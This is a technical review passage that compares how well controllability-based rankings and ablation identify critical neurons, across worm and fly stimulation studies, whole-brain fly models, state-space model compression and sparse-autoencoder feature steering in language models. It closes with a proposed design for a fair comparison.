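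The atlas gives more support for AVJ, an interneuron class that the same analysis linked to control of motor neurons but that nobody had tested. Stimulating AVJR activated AVDR, which belongs to a class active when a stimulus makes the worm crawl backwards. This suggests that AVJ can affect backward movement, but only an ablation could show that the worm depends on AVJ.

Control loss ignores connection strengths, so failing to predict the size of responses does not refute it. Routes missing from the wiring diagram are a bigger problem, because a signal that travels outside the synapses could bypass a bottleneck and reduce a predicted control loss to zero. But such signals may add less control than the number of cells they reach suggests, because many cells receive the same signal and may respond together. Synapses that transmit nothing cause the opposite error, making the network seem to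 have more spare capacity than it does. The atlas cannot show how these errors balance for PDB or the rear DD neurons, because those cells lie outside the head.

Randi and colleagues also worked with immobilised worms of a strain that normally crawls at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The size and even the sign of a response could vary from trial to trial, so a ranking by average response could miss a neuron that matters only in certain states. Simulations of spontaneous activity based on the measured responses matched recordings better than the wiring-based model did, and matched best when the researchers drove only six neurons. The researchers chose those six because they improved the match, so the result is a reason to test them but doesn't independently prove that they are important.

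### Later work on the atlas

Adding up each neuron's measured effects on the others would give a steering ranking for much of the worm's head. However, 20 of the 188 head neurons could not be ranked from the version of the data in *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), which includes stimulation results for only the other 168. Researchers are also still comparing the wiring network with the network of measured signals. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Dvali, Seguin and colleagues whose title describes the architecture of the two networks as "diverging".

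Newer models can simulate the stimulation experiment. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Before any stimulation, the network settles into a state where its forward neurons are more active than its reversal neurons, and the simulated steering effects are changes from that state. The simulated stimulus lasts until activity settles, whereas the laser pulse in the experiment lasted at most half a second. Slow neurons could therefore rank higher in the simulation than in the atlas even if the model were perfect.

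Silencing experiments give some support to using wiring to predict the effects of ablation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes brain-wide recordings in which highly connected neurons were strongly associated with correlated activity across the worm's brain. Inhibiting several of these neurons disrupted the correlations. This result supports connection count as a predictor, not control loss. It does not show which neurons mattered most, because the experiment inhibited several.

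## Activating and silencing neurons in the fly

The laser experiments in the worm only removed neurons, so they could not show whether the neurons whose loss affects behaviour are also the best ones for steering it. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers can activate and silence the same neurons, in a live animal and in a computer model of its brain. In the fly experiments, controllability means either the steering effect (what happens when a neuron is activated) or drivability (how strongly a taste or touch activates it). None of these experiments measures control loss.

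The live experiments use fly strains called driver lines. As Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) explain in *Connectomes*, these strains make a protein, GAL4, that switches on an added gene in chosen cells. In a split-GAL4 line, two overlapping groups of cells each make half of GAL4, and the added gene works only where the groups overlap, which is often a single cell type. The added gene can encode a protein that excites the cells under red light or one that silences them under green light.

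### A spiking model of the whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from a wiring diagram with about 50 million synapses. Each neuron has a voltage *v* that rests at −52 millivolts, and it fires when *v* reaches −45:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms
dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here *g* is the neuron's recent input. When a neuron fires, *g* in each of its targets jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up if the neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. An algorithm assigns these signs by predicting each neuron's transmitter from electron-microscope images. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 value. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second produced about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the base of the fly's proboscis (its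 feeding tube).

By these equations, one spike through one synapse raises the target's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A neuron would need about 160 synapses onto a resting target to make it fire with a single spike. With fewer synapses, the effects of several spikes or several input neurons have to add up.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it. Activating an inhibitory neuron on its own therefore has no effect, because its targets are already silent.

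### Predictions for feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. In the model, sugar-sensing neurons firing 10 times a second activated 45 neurons, and at 200 times a second they activated 455. Shiu and colleagues activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons alone to see whether MN9 fired. They also silenced each one while the sugar-sensing neurons fired at eight rates between 50 and 120 times a second. They counted a neuron as required if silencing it reduced MN9's firing to 80% of normal or less at any of those rates.

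Activating any one of 47 neurons made MN9 fire, but only 14 of the 47 were also required. When water-sensing neurons supplied the input, the figures were 39 and nine. So most neurons that can steer the output are individually dispensable. The disagreement would probably be larger over the whole brain, because the 200 neurons were those with the highest drivability, which leaves out idle neurons like unit *d* in the invented network.

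The live experiments tested these kinds of prediction separately.

| Prediction | Cell types tested in flies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Activation lifts the proboscis | 11 | 10 |
| Activation does not lift it | 95 | 91 |
| Silencing reduces the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Silencing does not reduce it | 5 | 4 |

The activation result is strong. Of the 106 types, 14 lifted the proboscis in live flies when activated, so 11 types picked at random would have included one or two of them. The overall accuracy of 95% is less impressive, because predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. The silencing result is much weaker evidence, since a match at least this good would occur by chance about one time in 15. Both comparisons are yes-or-no, and the paper gives only counts. A researcher could calculate the rank correlation between activation and silencing effects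 from the simulation results that Shiu and colleagues have released.

Activating the cell type Phantom extends the proboscis in flies but not in the model. Phantom seems to inhibit another inhibitory type, Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that excites MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that activating Phantom in a real fly releases Roundup from this inhibition. In the model, Scapula is silent at rest and does not inhibit Roundup, so activating Phantom has no inhibition to remove.

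In another failure, the model predicted no effect from activating or silencing Usnea, but both have effects in flies. Blocking a gene that neurons need to make peptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so Usnea may act through peptide signals, which the wiring diagram does not show. The model's accuracy also depends on correctly predicting whether connections are excitatory or inhibitory. Treating the transmitter glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory raised the false-positive rate in the activation screen from 1% to 16%.

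The model did well on a second behaviour, in which touch-sensitive neurons make the fly groom its antennae. One group of these neurons has 103 synapses onto a neuron called aBN1, and another group has 78. The model predicted that only the first group would drive aBN1 strongly, and recordings in live flies matched this prediction. When Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group could drive aBN1 as well. Synapse counts would therefore have been a poor guide to how strongly each group drives aBN1.

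### Neurons that stop a walking fly

Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, used the same brain model to study halting. They first found three cell types, Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake, that stop a walking fly when activated. They then activated each type together with neurons that make the fly walk. Brake stopped all walking, whether forwards, backwards or turning. When they paired Foxglove with P9, which normally makes the fly walk forwards while turning, the fly pivoted on the spot. Bluebell suppressed both the forward walking and the turning that P9 produces.

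Simulating the same pairs suggested why. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Bluebell reduced the firing of most of the descending neurons that P9 activates, while Foxglove inhibited only one of them, oDN1. In simulations with another walking neuron, BPN, Foxglove strongly inhibited a descending neuron called BDN2, but Bluebell did not. Because Foxglove and Bluebell are both inhibitory, in this model they affect steering only when the walking neurons are active.

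Sapkal and colleagues then made driver lines for oDN1 and BDN2. Activating either type made flies start walking, but only silencing BDN2 slowed them. BDN2's activity also rose and fell with forward speed in the three flies they recorded.

The simulations underestimated Brake's effect. When Brake was activated together with BPN, it inhibited only some of the descending neurons in the model, whereas real flies stopped completely. Brake also acts in the nerve cord, where it increases resistance at the leg joints, but the model contains only the brain.

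### Neurons tested both ways

*Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2022) has the best data for comparing activation with silencing in live flies. It covers ten cell types whose activation extends the proboscis. Seven receive input directly from the sugar-sensing neurons, and three (Fdg, Bract and Roundup) lie deeper in the circuit. Silencing reduced the response to a 50-millimolar sugar solution for six of the seven direct types and none of the deeper ones. The 2024 paper counts five of the ten types as required, and doesn't explain why the number is five rather than six.

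The table adds the two walking types and two grooming types, aBN1 and aBN2, for which Shiu and colleagues cite earlier experiments.

| | Silencing reduces the behaviour | Silencing has no detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation triggers the behaviour** | Six direct taste types, aBN1, aBN2, BDN2 | One direct taste type, Fdg, Bract, Roundup, oDN1 |
| **Activation does not trigger it** | None reported | None reported |

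Fdg appears to belong in the top right because the sugar test did not drive it enough. It did not respond when sugar touched the proboscis, so silencing it during that test removed little or no activity. It did respond when the researchers activated sugar-sensing neurons with light, perhaps because the light also reached sensors in the throat or legs. In terms of the product formula, Fdg has a large steering effect but almost no drivability in the sugar test.

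Bract and Roundup do respond to sugar on the proboscis, so redundancy is a better explanation for them. The wiring diagram contains several routes from the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9. Redundancy may depend on how strong the taste is. When Shiu and colleagues doubled the sugar concentration, silencing had an effect for only two of the direct types. In the model, silencing had its largest effects when the sugar-sensing neurons fired slowly.

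Silencing Bract or Roundup did reduce the response to water in the 2024 experiments, so both types belong in the top left of the table when the stimulus is water. The water tests used thirsty flies and the sugar tests used hungry ones, so the strength of the stimulus may not be the only reason for the difference. The sugar tests may also have missed smaller effects. With 50 flies in each group, a standard statistical test would miss a drop in responses from 80% to 60% about half the time.

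The data don't settle the matter for oDN1. Sapkal and colleagues suggest that it is either redundant or active only in certain contexts. Recording from it during ordinary walking would help distinguish the two, because it should be active if it is redundant and silent if it is context-specific.

Usnea is in the top left but is still puzzling. It responds to water and not to sugar, yet silencing it weakens the response to sugar. This can happen if a neuron is active at rest, because silencing it removes a steady signal that sugar does not change. Usnea connects back onto the taste-sensing neurons and may adjust their sensitivity.

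The bottom row is empty largely because of which neurons the researchers chose to test. The published silencing results for sugar cover only neuron types whose activation had already worked, so they cannot show how often silencing finds a neuron that activation misses. The model's equations allow such neurons. For example, suppose two neurons each have 30 synapses onto a third and fire at a steady 100 spikes a second. Each alone raises the third neuron's voltage by an average of 4.1 millivolts, less than the 7 it needs to fire, but together they raise it by 8.3. Silencing either one therefore stops the third neuron from firing, even though activating either one alone would not make it fire.

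### What activation can and cannot establish

The result of activating a neuron depends on how strongly the researcher drives it. Raising the simulated firing rate in the screen from 50 to 200 spikes a second added five false positives. In live flies, the brightness of the light determines how strongly the neurons fire. They may fire more strongly than they would in response to any natural taste, so the behaviour may arise by a route the fly does not ordinarily use.

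Driver lines also limit how precisely an experiment can rank single neurons. The Bluebell line often also labels a neighbouring neuron called Bluebird, and Sapkal and colleagues needed a second line to establish that Bluebell was responsible for suppressing turning. Even a line that labels only one type of neuron usually labels every neuron of that type on both sides of the brain, whereas the simulations of feeding silenced one neuron at a time. If the left and right copies can replace each other, silencing a single neuron in the model will underestimate the effect of silencing the whole type in a fly.

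Formal controllability would also require much more than making MN9 fire. It would require independent control of all sixteen motor neurons that move the proboscis. In the model, sugar raises the firing of at least four of them together. Researchers could calculate control loss for the fly with the taste-sensing neurons as inputs and all sixteen motor neurons as outputs, but these activation and silencing experiments do not measure it.

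### How much of walking depends on the wiring

Shiu and colleagues checked that the wiring mattered by randomly shuffling the connection weights. With the sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run of the real network but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. However, the shuffle destroys almost every feature of the wiring at once, so it cannot show which feature the response depends on.

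Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, used finer controls. They simulated the leg circuits in two wiring diagrams, MaleCNS and MANC, with about 10,000 neurons each. They gave input only to two neurons whose activation makes a fly walk forwards. For each diagram they built 30 rewired networks. Some kept only the number of connections, while others also kept the number between particular leg segments and neuron families.

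They measured rhythm and coordination separately. Coordination is how well the motor neurons that extend a joint alternate with those that flex it. The coordination score S is the average of −*r* over 20 pairs of opposing groups, where *r* is the correlation between the two groups' activities. A pair counts as zero if either group's activity barely varies. Perfect alternation in every pair would give a score of 1.

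| | MaleCNS | MANC |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired networks at least as rhythmic as the real one | 9 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| S in the real network | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Highest S in any rewired network | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Many wirings can therefore produce a rhythm, but none of the rewired networks coordinated opposing muscles as well as the real ones. This is because neurons in the real networks that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group, often through an intermediate neuron.

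To test this explanation, Guan and colleagues swapped connections between opposing groups of motor neurons, while changing the total excitation and inhibition of a typical motor neuron by no more than about 4%. The score fell to −0.08 in MaleCNS and −0.10 in MANC, so the opposing groups tended to be active together. Swapping connections within each group left most of the coordination intact. MaleCNS met all the criteria that the researchers had set in advance for the main measurement periods. MANC did not, partly because too many motor neurons stopped oscillating. The researchers designed this stronger test after seeing that an earlier version, which moved about half as much input, had also missed its criteria.

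The study did not rank neurons or test live flies, but it affects which outcome to use for an ablation ranking. A researcher who silences neurons in such a model and scores the loss of rhythm ranks them by their part in a rhythm that many other wirings produce equally well. Guan and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which a three-neuron circuit was necessary and sufficient for the leg rhythm. That result can still hold, because a rewired network may generate its rhythm with different neurons.

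### Estimating influence by random stimulation

These models all assume that synapse counts indicate how strongly neurons affect one another. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the effects instead. The "effectome" is a matrix W whose entries give the direct effect of each neuron on every other.

Recording activity without intervening can give the wrong answer. Suppose neuron X has no effect on neuron Y, but a hidden neuron excites both. Their activities will rise and fall together, and a regression of Y on X will find an effect that does not exist. Pospisil and colleagues would therefore make a laser flicker at random onto X, which has been engineered to respond to light. In the simplest case, the estimated effect is

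covariance of laser and Y / covariance of laser and X

The hidden neuron doesn't influence the laser, so with enough data its contribution averages out. If the laser and the hidden neuron affect X equally, ordinary regression gives an effect of 0.5 in this example, while the laser method gives the correct answer of zero. Statisticians call the laser an instrumental variable.

The fly brain has more than ten billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to estimate one by one from scratch. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues use the wiring diagram as a starting guess, which they then correct with data. The guess for each pair is proportional to its synapse count, with a sign for excitation or inhibition. In simulations of 121,327 neurons, this reduced the error at least tenfold. The starting guess was good because the simulated effects were a distorted copy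 of the wiring diagram. If real effects depend heavily on signals outside synapses, as some do in the worm, correcting the guess will take more data.

Pospisil and colleagues also rank groups of neurons to decide which to stimulate first. They treat the wiring diagram as W and calculate its modes, as in modal controllability. They rank the groups that make up the slowest-fading modes first, because activity in those groups should have the largest total effect on the brain. Most of these groups are small enough to stimulate and record. But the ranking is based on the assumption that every mode is equally likely to receive input, so it is little help in predicting which groups a particular taste or touch would drive.

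With constant input, (I − W)⁻¹ takes the place of the matrix R in the product formula, so a measured effectome would let one predict ablation effects without silencing any neurons. Pospisil and colleagues have tested their method only in simulation, and they expect the effects to vary with the state of the nervous system. Predictions from an effectome measured in a resting fly might therefore fail for one that is walking or feeding.

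## Tests in artificial networks

Artificial networks avoid most of the obstacles that limited the worm and fly experiments, because researchers know every weight, can record every unit and can repeat an intervention on exactly the same input. In the studies below, controllability means drivability, the steering effect or a combination of the two. It excludes control loss, which cannot distinguish between the units of a fully connected layer.

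### Gramian scores for hidden units

Moon's two scores for a hidden unit, its squared drivability and its squared effect on the output, are the diagonal entries of the controllability and observability Gramians

W_C = BBᵀ and W_O = CᵀC

where B holds the slope of each hidden unit's activity with respect to each input, and C the slope of each output with respect to each hidden unit. Each Gramian has only one term because the method treats all the hidden layers as a single state with no recurrence.

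To combine the two, Moon takes the eigenvectors of W_C W_O, which are patterns of activity across the hidden units, or modes. The square root of a mode's eigenvalue is its Hankel singular value, σ. It is large if the inputs easily excite the mode and the mode strongly affects the output. The importance of unit *j* is

Imp(j) = Σᵢ σᵢvᵢⱼ²

where vᵢⱼ is the unit's part in mode *i*.

The smaller of the two worked examples has one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. With an input of 0.5, the scores are as follows. The last column is not in the paper, which does not test any of its scores by ablation. Anyone can compute it from the weights, all of which are in the paper, by setting each unit to zero and recalculating the output, which is 0.144 when the network is intact.

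| Unit | Squared drivability | Squared effect on output | Importance | Change in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | 0.548 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.073 |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | 0.215 | 0.474 | 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | 0.005 | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Layer 1 scores zero because C leaves out indirect routes to the output, yet the unit with the highest importance is in that layer. A network with one input has only one mode, which is the column B scaled to a length of 1. The mode's Hankel singular value, 0.288, is the slope of the output with respect to the input, and it multiplies every unit's score equally. The importance ranking is therefore the same as the drivability ranking, regardless of the units' effects on the output.

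Ablation ranks the first unit of layer 2 highest and reverses the order of the two weakest units. The rank correlation is 0.6, and a random ordering of four units would reach that value about one time in five.

The score can be repaired by counting indirect routes to the output, so that units in layer 1 also get a slope, and by replacing drivability with the unit's activity at the chosen input. Multiplying slope by activity gives 0.084, 0.009, 0.145 and 0.014, which are close to the measured effects and in the same order. But these changes turn the score into attribution patching with a replacement value of zero, which uses little control theory.

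Moon's other example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and two outputs. The third unit of the second layer scores 0.006, fifth out of six, and the paper describes its importance as very low. Setting it to zero changes the outputs by 0.059 (the square root of the summed squares), the third-largest effect; the largest is 0.081. Small changes in the input barely change the unit's activity, but the outputs depend on that activity, which is −0.13. The rank correlation between scores and effects over all six units is 0.71, which is again compatible with chance. Neither example is large enough to show whether such scores would find the critical units of a working network.

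### Removing directions instead of units

Engineers normally use Hankel singular values to simplify a system through balanced truncation. This procedure also serves as an ablation test that removes directions, which are weighted combinations of units.

Suppose two units both copy the input, and the output is half of one plus half of the other. The input can change the units' sum but not their difference, so the Hankel singular values are 1 and 0. Balanced truncation discards the difference without changing the output, but removing either unit halves the output. A network can therefore have many directions that can be discarded without changing its output, even when removing any single unit would change it.

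In a recurrent linear system, W_O also has terms for the later effects of a state on the output, just as the controllability Gramian has terms for the later effects of a pulse. Truncation keeps the directions with the largest σ. For any input of size 1, the error in the output is then at most twice the sum of the discarded values. A direction is kept only if it has both a strong input and a strong output. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) applies the method to a language-model architecture and describes it in terms of memory, with truncation first removing directions that the model writes but never reads or reads but never writes.

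The error bound holds exactly for the linear recurrences inside state-space models, which process a sequence by updating a hidden state at each step. Chahine and colleagues truncate these recurrences during training. At each cut, they keep the fewest directions whose Hankel singular values make up a set share of the total, such as 90%. The table gives the largest cut reported for each task, with accuracies averaged over the best three of five runs.

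| Task | State size before and after | Accuracy at full size | Cut during training | Small from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 384 → 57 | 86.5% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| sMNIST (digits, pixel by pixel) | 256 → 13 | 97.3% | 95.9% | 92.6% |
| ListOps (nested operations) | 256 → 82 | 49.7% | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| AAN (related papers) | 256 → 84 | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 192 → 95 | 84.7% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
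| Pathfinder (tracing lines) | 256 → 35 | 98.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% |

Cutting down a large model beats training a small one on the first three tasks but not on the other three. Chahine and colleagues point out that accuracy on AAN and Pathfinder hardly depends on state size anyway.

These figures are weak evidence about which directions were critical. For most tasks the cuts came in the first 10% of training, so the model could make up for any loss during the other 90%. To test the ranking, the cut model should also be compared with one that lost the same number of random directions, not with one that was small from the start. Any early ranking assumes that the order will not change much later, and the study does support this. In a small model with eight state dimensions, the order of the Hankel singular values settled after an initial period, and directions that began as unimportant seldom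 became important.

Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, instead truncate the model after training, which is closer to ordinary ablation. During training, they add a penalty that makes the Hankel singular values fall off quickly. When Chahine and colleagues tried this kind of penalty on sMNIST, accuracy was 95.9% with all 256 dimensions, 95.8% with 28 and 91.7% with 13. Ranking by Hankel singular value evidently identified directions the model could do without, though the penalty had trained the model to have such directions.

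### Removing directions from ordinary classifiers

Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, extend the idea to nonlinear image classifiers without any such preparation. In place of the controllability Gramian they use the covariance of a layer's activity over a sample of images, which shows how strongly real inputs drive each direction. In place of the observability Gramian they average the squared slopes of the class scores with respect to the layer's activity. If these matrices are G_c and G_o, the balanced ranking comes from the eigenvalues of

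G_c^½ G_o G_c^½

For each ranking, the researchers keep the fewest directions that account for 99.99% of the eigenvalue total in each layer. They apply mean ablation to the remaining directions, setting them to their average values, and leave the network's weights unchanged.

| What remains | MNIST: size | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1,024 | 96.60% | 4,608 | 54.45% |
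| Directions the inputs drive | 998 | 96.60% | 4,319 | 54.53% |
| Directions that affect the output | 661 | 96.60% | 2,199 | 54.52% |
| Directions that do both | 277 | 96.00% | 1,339 | 53.71% |
| Single units, same layer sizes | 277 | 34.50% | 1,339 | 11.40% |

This is the clearest removal test of a control-based ranking in a trained network. Removing nearly three-quarters of the directions caused 12 extra errors on 2,000 digits and 74 on 10,000 photographs. Drivability alone is a poor guide to which directions matter, because the images drive almost every direction in these networks but most of those directions have little effect on the answer.

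Accuracy alone makes the result look somewhat better than it is. On the digits, the cross-entropy loss, which penalises misplaced confidence as well as errors, rose by 27%. The balanced ranking keeps only 10 directions in the last hidden layer, but this is less impressive than it seems. The output is a linear function of that layer with 10 class scores, so no more than 10 directions could affect it. Because the three rankings kept different numbers of directions, the table does not show that the balanced ranking would beat the others if they all kept the same number.

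The last row is the most relevant to single units. Removing whole units to reach the same layer sizes left the photograph classifier barely above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. As in the two-unit example, the likely reason is that the spare capacity lies in combinations of units. But the comparison is not quite fair, because removing a unit sets it to zero instead of its average. Hamadouche and Hussain also give no rule for choosing which units to remove, so a better choice might have done less damage.

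After retraining, the damaged networks recovered to 91.75% accuracy on digits and 55.22% on photographs, the latter higher than at the start. New networks trained from scratch with the balanced layer sizes reached 95.45% and 54.44%. These headline results are useful for building smaller networks, but they provide little evidence about which directions were critical, since the new networks reused the layer sizes and none of the directions.

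### Silencing, amplifying and damping the same neurons

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) come closer to comparing ablation with steering on the same neurons. They trained a network with 512 recurrent neurons to move along a virtual track and stop in a reward zone. The zone was unmarked on half the trials, so the network had to compute its position by adding up its speed over time.

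The researchers ranked the neurons in four ways. Two rankings used each neuron's part in the first and second principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in the network's activity. The third used the correlation between a neuron's activity and position. The fourth, the displacement score, used ablation. The researchers silenced a neuron's connections to the other recurrent neurons and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They then silenced the top eight neurons in each ranking, or multiplied their output by 2.25 or 0.30.

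Groups of less than 2% of the network's neurons shifted the stopping place predictably when the neurons were chosen for their effects on behaviour. Groups chosen by their neurons' part in a principal component had to be larger. Neurons with similar activity could also differ greatly in their influence. The three activity-based rankings are closest to drivability, so these results are further evidence that drivability alone does not identify the neurons that matter.

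Neurons with high silencing scores were, as expected, important to silence, but they were also good places to amplify or damp activity. Some of this agreement follows from the design, because scaling and silencing rank neurons identically in a linear network. The experiment would have had to add a signal to find neurons that are inactive but could strongly affect the network. A test of controllability itself would have needed to rank neurons by their steering effect or by a Gramian.

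The interventions also gave consistent results for the first two principal components, showing that they are necessary for the behaviour and that changing them steers it. Holding either component at zero disrupted the task. Holding both at their normal values near the reward zone made the network stop all along the track, while holding them at values from distant parts of the track prevented it from stopping at all.

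A principal component's share of the variation in activity was a poor guide to its importance. The sixth component accounts for 4.1% of the variation, but clamping it reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%. The third, which tracks speed, seemed to matter only when speeds differed from those in training.

The connections showed a similar pattern. Hawes and Nolan split the weight matrix into 512 components and kept only the strongest. Five were enough for more than 75% of the reward, but exceeding 99% took at least 224, and coping with unfamiliar speeds took more than 128. The weaker components correct errors in the estimate of position. Truncation methods therefore risk removing components that look expendable on the training inputs but may be essential on others. Hamadouche and Hussain acknowledge the same risk for their own ranking. Ranking by Hankel singular values might have worked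 better here than ranking by connection strength, because it accounts for the effect on the output.

### Neurons and features in language models

Language-model researchers usually use "controllability" to mean the steering effect. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), for example, defines a neuron's controllability as the ability to adjust the model's output probabilities precisely by changing the neuron's activity. Much of the later work concerns features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

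What activates a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is often quite different from what the feature does to the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature an input score, for how well it captures patterns in the text, and an output score, for how recognisable its effect on the model's output is. Features rarely score high on both. When they discarded features with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold.

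The input score is only loosely related to drivability, because a feature can capture a pattern well and still be weakly active. But if drivability is also negatively related to steering effect, ablation and steering rankings will agree less than they would if the two were unrelated. If drivability and steering effect vary equally, a correlation of −0.5 between them lowers the expected agreement from 0.71 to 0.5.

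Other work confirms that activity is a poor basis for choosing which features to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests several statistics that link a feature's activity to the desired behaviour, and finds that the top-scoring features are not the best ones for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much they change the model's confidence in the next token. Steering with the selected features worked better than using all features on each of three models, and also worked better than selecting by output score. Both selection methods measure effects on the output, so their success shows only that one steering measurement predicts another.

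*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested whether a score for a feature's output side also predicts the effect of ablating it. It picked features whose output direction points at a single token, then set them to zero in eight combinations of model and autoencoder. The token's logit fell significantly in all eight. Each feature had a randomly chosen control from the same autoencoder whose average activity, when active, was within a factor of two of the feature's own, so the fall is unlikely to reflect activity alone.

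The two criteria agree here, but this is to be expected, because removing an active feature that raises a token's logit will usually lower that logit. The change in the token's rank is a better test of whether the model depended on the feature. The paper describes the features of LlamaScope, a family of autoencoders, as locally redundant, because the token tended to keep roughly the same rank among the candidates after a feature was removed.

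*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used a classifier to judge, from the values of all 9,216 neurons in the language model BERT, whether a person or a machine had written a text. The study selected between 53 and 92 of these neurons, patched their values between texts to test sufficiency, and replaced their values with averages (mean ablation) to test necessity. For the one text generator with a clear effect, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 1.06 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. For the other five generators, removing more neurons made little difference.

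The paper attributes the small effect to thousands of other neurons that carry the same information. That is plausible, but the ablation changed only the classifier's input. BERT itself never ran without the neurons, so the result concerns how redundantly its neurons encode information and doesn't test whether BERT needs them.

Redundancy also appears when researchers suppress features by steering them downwards. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them did not impair unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the model's answers to placeholder text. Random directions that disturbed the model's activity by the same amount did not have this effect in any of the three models tested. Ranking features individually, by either ablation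 or downward steering, would have missed this group.

Small groups can also be easy to find. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces agreement between "an" and a following vowel to six neurons in six layers. It tests necessity by zeroing the group, with six random neurons as a baseline. It tests sufficiency by zeroing every other neuron in those layers except a few that are always on. This is the stricter standard of sufficiency, which steering cannot meet. Making the six neurons more active could still have little effect if the model already strongly prefers the right word.

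### How to run a fair comparison

A direct comparison would need the controllability and ablation scores of every unit in one network. The recurrent network of 512 neurons is a good size, because silencing each neuron, adding a signal to it and subtracting a signal from it would take 1,536 runs of the test set. In a language model, the comparison could use a single layer, to avoid mixing a unit's importance with its depth in the network. The sample must include idle units and be chosen without using either score, or it would leave out the units on which the two criteria are most likely to disagree.

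The ablation and steering rankings should use the same inputs and the same output measure, such as the correct article's score minus the wrong one's when the model chooses between "a" and "an". Computing each ranking separately on two halves of the inputs shows how reliable it is. If the correlation between halves is 0.6 for the ablation ranking and 0.8 for the steering ranking, noise limits the correlation between the two rankings to about √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.69, even if the true rankings are identical.

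The size of the perturbation needs the most care. Mean ablation moves a unit to its average on each input, typically a shift of one standard deviation. Steering should therefore add and subtract one standard deviation to match. Any reliable disagreement between the two methods in a network without loops is then evidence of nonlinearity.

Steering a feature in both directions matters because the two directions can have unrelated effects. *Many Are My Names* describes storytelling features that bring out the model's assistant persona when steered negatively.

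A separate ranking should use signals of equal size for every unit, because someone who wants to steer a network cares how much effect a signal has for its size. In a language model, "equal" can mean that each signal changes the next layer's input by the same amount, so that the arbitrary scale of a unit's weights doesn't affect the result.

Testing features at a single signal strength is not enough to rank them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) increased the strength for each feature until the output responded. In one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features had produced no response at the highest strength tried, and in a deeper layer 46% had produced none. A ranking at any single strength in the tested range would leave nearly half the deeper layer's features tied at the bottom.

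Activity and weight norm (the overall size of a unit's weights) are the baselines to beat. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ablates neurons one at a time and compares the loss of accuracy with weight magnitude, and the same check would be needed for steering. Suppose ablation and steering correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with weight norm at 0.7. The correlation that remains after allowing for weight norm is

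(0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.22

so most of the apparent agreement would come from the weights. The Gramian scores belong in the same comparison, with indirect routes to the output included.

The last step is to test groups of neurons. Using half the inputs, a researcher would choose the top eight neurons by ablation, by steering and by each baseline. She would then silence and amplify each group on the other half, do the same to random groups with matching activity and weight norm, and repeat the whole procedure in several networks trained from different starting weights. If the ablation group did the most damage when silenced and the steering group moved the output furthest when amplified, the choice of criterion would matter in practice. But if the eight neurons with the largest weights did as well on both tests, neither criterion would be worth the extra effort.
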